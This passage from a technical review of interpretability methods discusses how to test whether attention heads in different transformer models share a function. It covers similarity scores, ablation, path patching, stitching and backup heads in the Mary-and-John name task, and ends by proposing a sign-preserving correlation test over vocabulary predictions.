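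Klabunde and colleagues found that no measure did best for language, images and graphs alike. Over all their tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The overlap of nearest neighbours did best for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Except in the layer test, the researchers compared only the last hidden layer of whole networks, so their ranking doesn't show which measure is best for individual heads.

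### Tests that intervene on the model

A similarity score only compares what two components do on a set of inputs. To find out what they contribute, researchers have to intervene on the network and observe the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews this work and recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

Ablation shows whether a model needs a head for a task, but the result depends on what replaces the head's output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

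Where a head is ablated also matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares ablating a head before the output projection, which it treats as correct, with a naive ablation after the projection, where the heads' contributions are already mixed.

Ablating random heads as a control can mislead too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated this control with eight more random selections and found that the result for Pythia 1B's induction heads depended mostly on which random heads were selected. It recommends using at least five selections when the control has a large or unexpected effect.

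Even a clean ablation can't establish a match. Two heads may perform different steps of the same computation even if removing either one lowers accuracy by ten points.

Patching is more specific, because it replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another. Wang and colleagues used a version called path patching, which lets the change reach only a chosen target. They ran the model on a sentence containing the names Mary and John, inserted one head's output from a sentence with other names, and kept all the other heads at their original outputs. The gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank for name movers and grew for negative name movers, a difference in sign that CKA ignores.

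*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a related test for a proposed algorithm. Researchers change one variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network's activations, and measure how often the algorithm and the network give the same output. Two heads that carry the same variable should both pass the test for that variable.

Stitching compares two networks directly by training a map, the stitcher, to convert the activations of one network's layer into input for the later layers of the other, then testing the combined network on the task. Success shows that the layer holds the information the task needs, in a form the stitcher can convert. Almudévar and Ortega stress that stitching has to work in both directions. A layer's input can always be stitched to its output, since the layer itself does the conversion, but the reverse may fail if the layer discards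 information.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) also transfers activity both ways and evaluates the match by the resulting behaviour. The number of maps it needs grows in proportion to the number of networks rather than the number of pairs.

However, a stitcher trained separately for each pair of heads can learn to multiply by −1, so, like Procrustes similarity, it can match heads whose outputs are opposite. A more flexible stitcher might do part of the computation itself. A test of whether two heads match should instead use a fixed map learned from the whole residual stream.

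Specially built inputs can separate explanations that ordinary inputs can't. The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. In ordinary sentences, both instructions lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore altered the names or their order, recorded the heads' outputs and inserted them into the original run. The table gives the resulting gap between the logits of the correct and the wrong name:

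| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer the wrong name on average. This method can only distinguish between hypotheses that someone has thought of, and its results may hold only for sentences of this kind.

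### Different components with the same function

Low similarity can mislead as well. In the same circuit, two heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads attend to the word after the first "John". The two types read from different tokens, so their pattern similarity score would be low. But both pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four with a reversed position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

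Backup heads are harder to find, because their function appears only when something else fails. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap between the two logits fell by only 5%. They identified eight "backup name movers" that took over. Four of these closely resembled name movers before the removal. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two focused on "John". A similarity score computed on the intact model might therefore miss half of the backups.

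A head can compensate for the loss of another head without having the same function. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after the name movers were removed. These heads had less to suppress, so they suppressed "Mary" less. The backup heads instead attended more to the name and copied it. Someone who saw only that both types offset the loss might wrongly group them together.

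Wang and colleagues suspect that backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The negative heads' contribution probably doesn't depend on dropout, since McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without it.

### Intervening on both sides of a match

Few studies seem to have intervened on matched components in two networks and compared the effects. Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons from five models but reported average effects, which don't show whether two matched neurons change the same predictions. Bali's comparison of attention heads' stability with the effects of ablating them has the same limitation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* repeated its procedure on GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 and found important heads in both, but it states that this doesn't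 show that the heads share a role.

McDougall and colleagues searched the weights of GPT-2 medium for the attention behaviour they had found in L10H7. The two strongest matches were among the three heads that most reduced the model's preference for the correct name in the Mary and John task. This is good evidence that a second model has heads of the same type, but not that any one of them is the counterpart of L10H7.

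A direct test could use the vocabulary, which models with the same tokenizer share. For head $i$, let $p_{-i}$ be the model's predictions without the head, and record the change for each possible next token $w$ at each position $t$:

$$\Delta_i(t,w) = \log p(w\mid t) - \log p_{-i}(w\mid t)$$

The correlation between $\Delta_i$ in one model and $\Delta_j$ in the other preserves the sign and doesn't require a map between residual streams. A name mover and a negative name mover should correlate negatively on the Mary and John sentences. To prevent backup heads from masking the effect, the test can hold all later heads at their original outputs, as path patching does. This excludes any effect a head has through those later heads, so heads that act mainly through others, such as the S-inhibition heads, need a second run in which the later heads' outputs can change.
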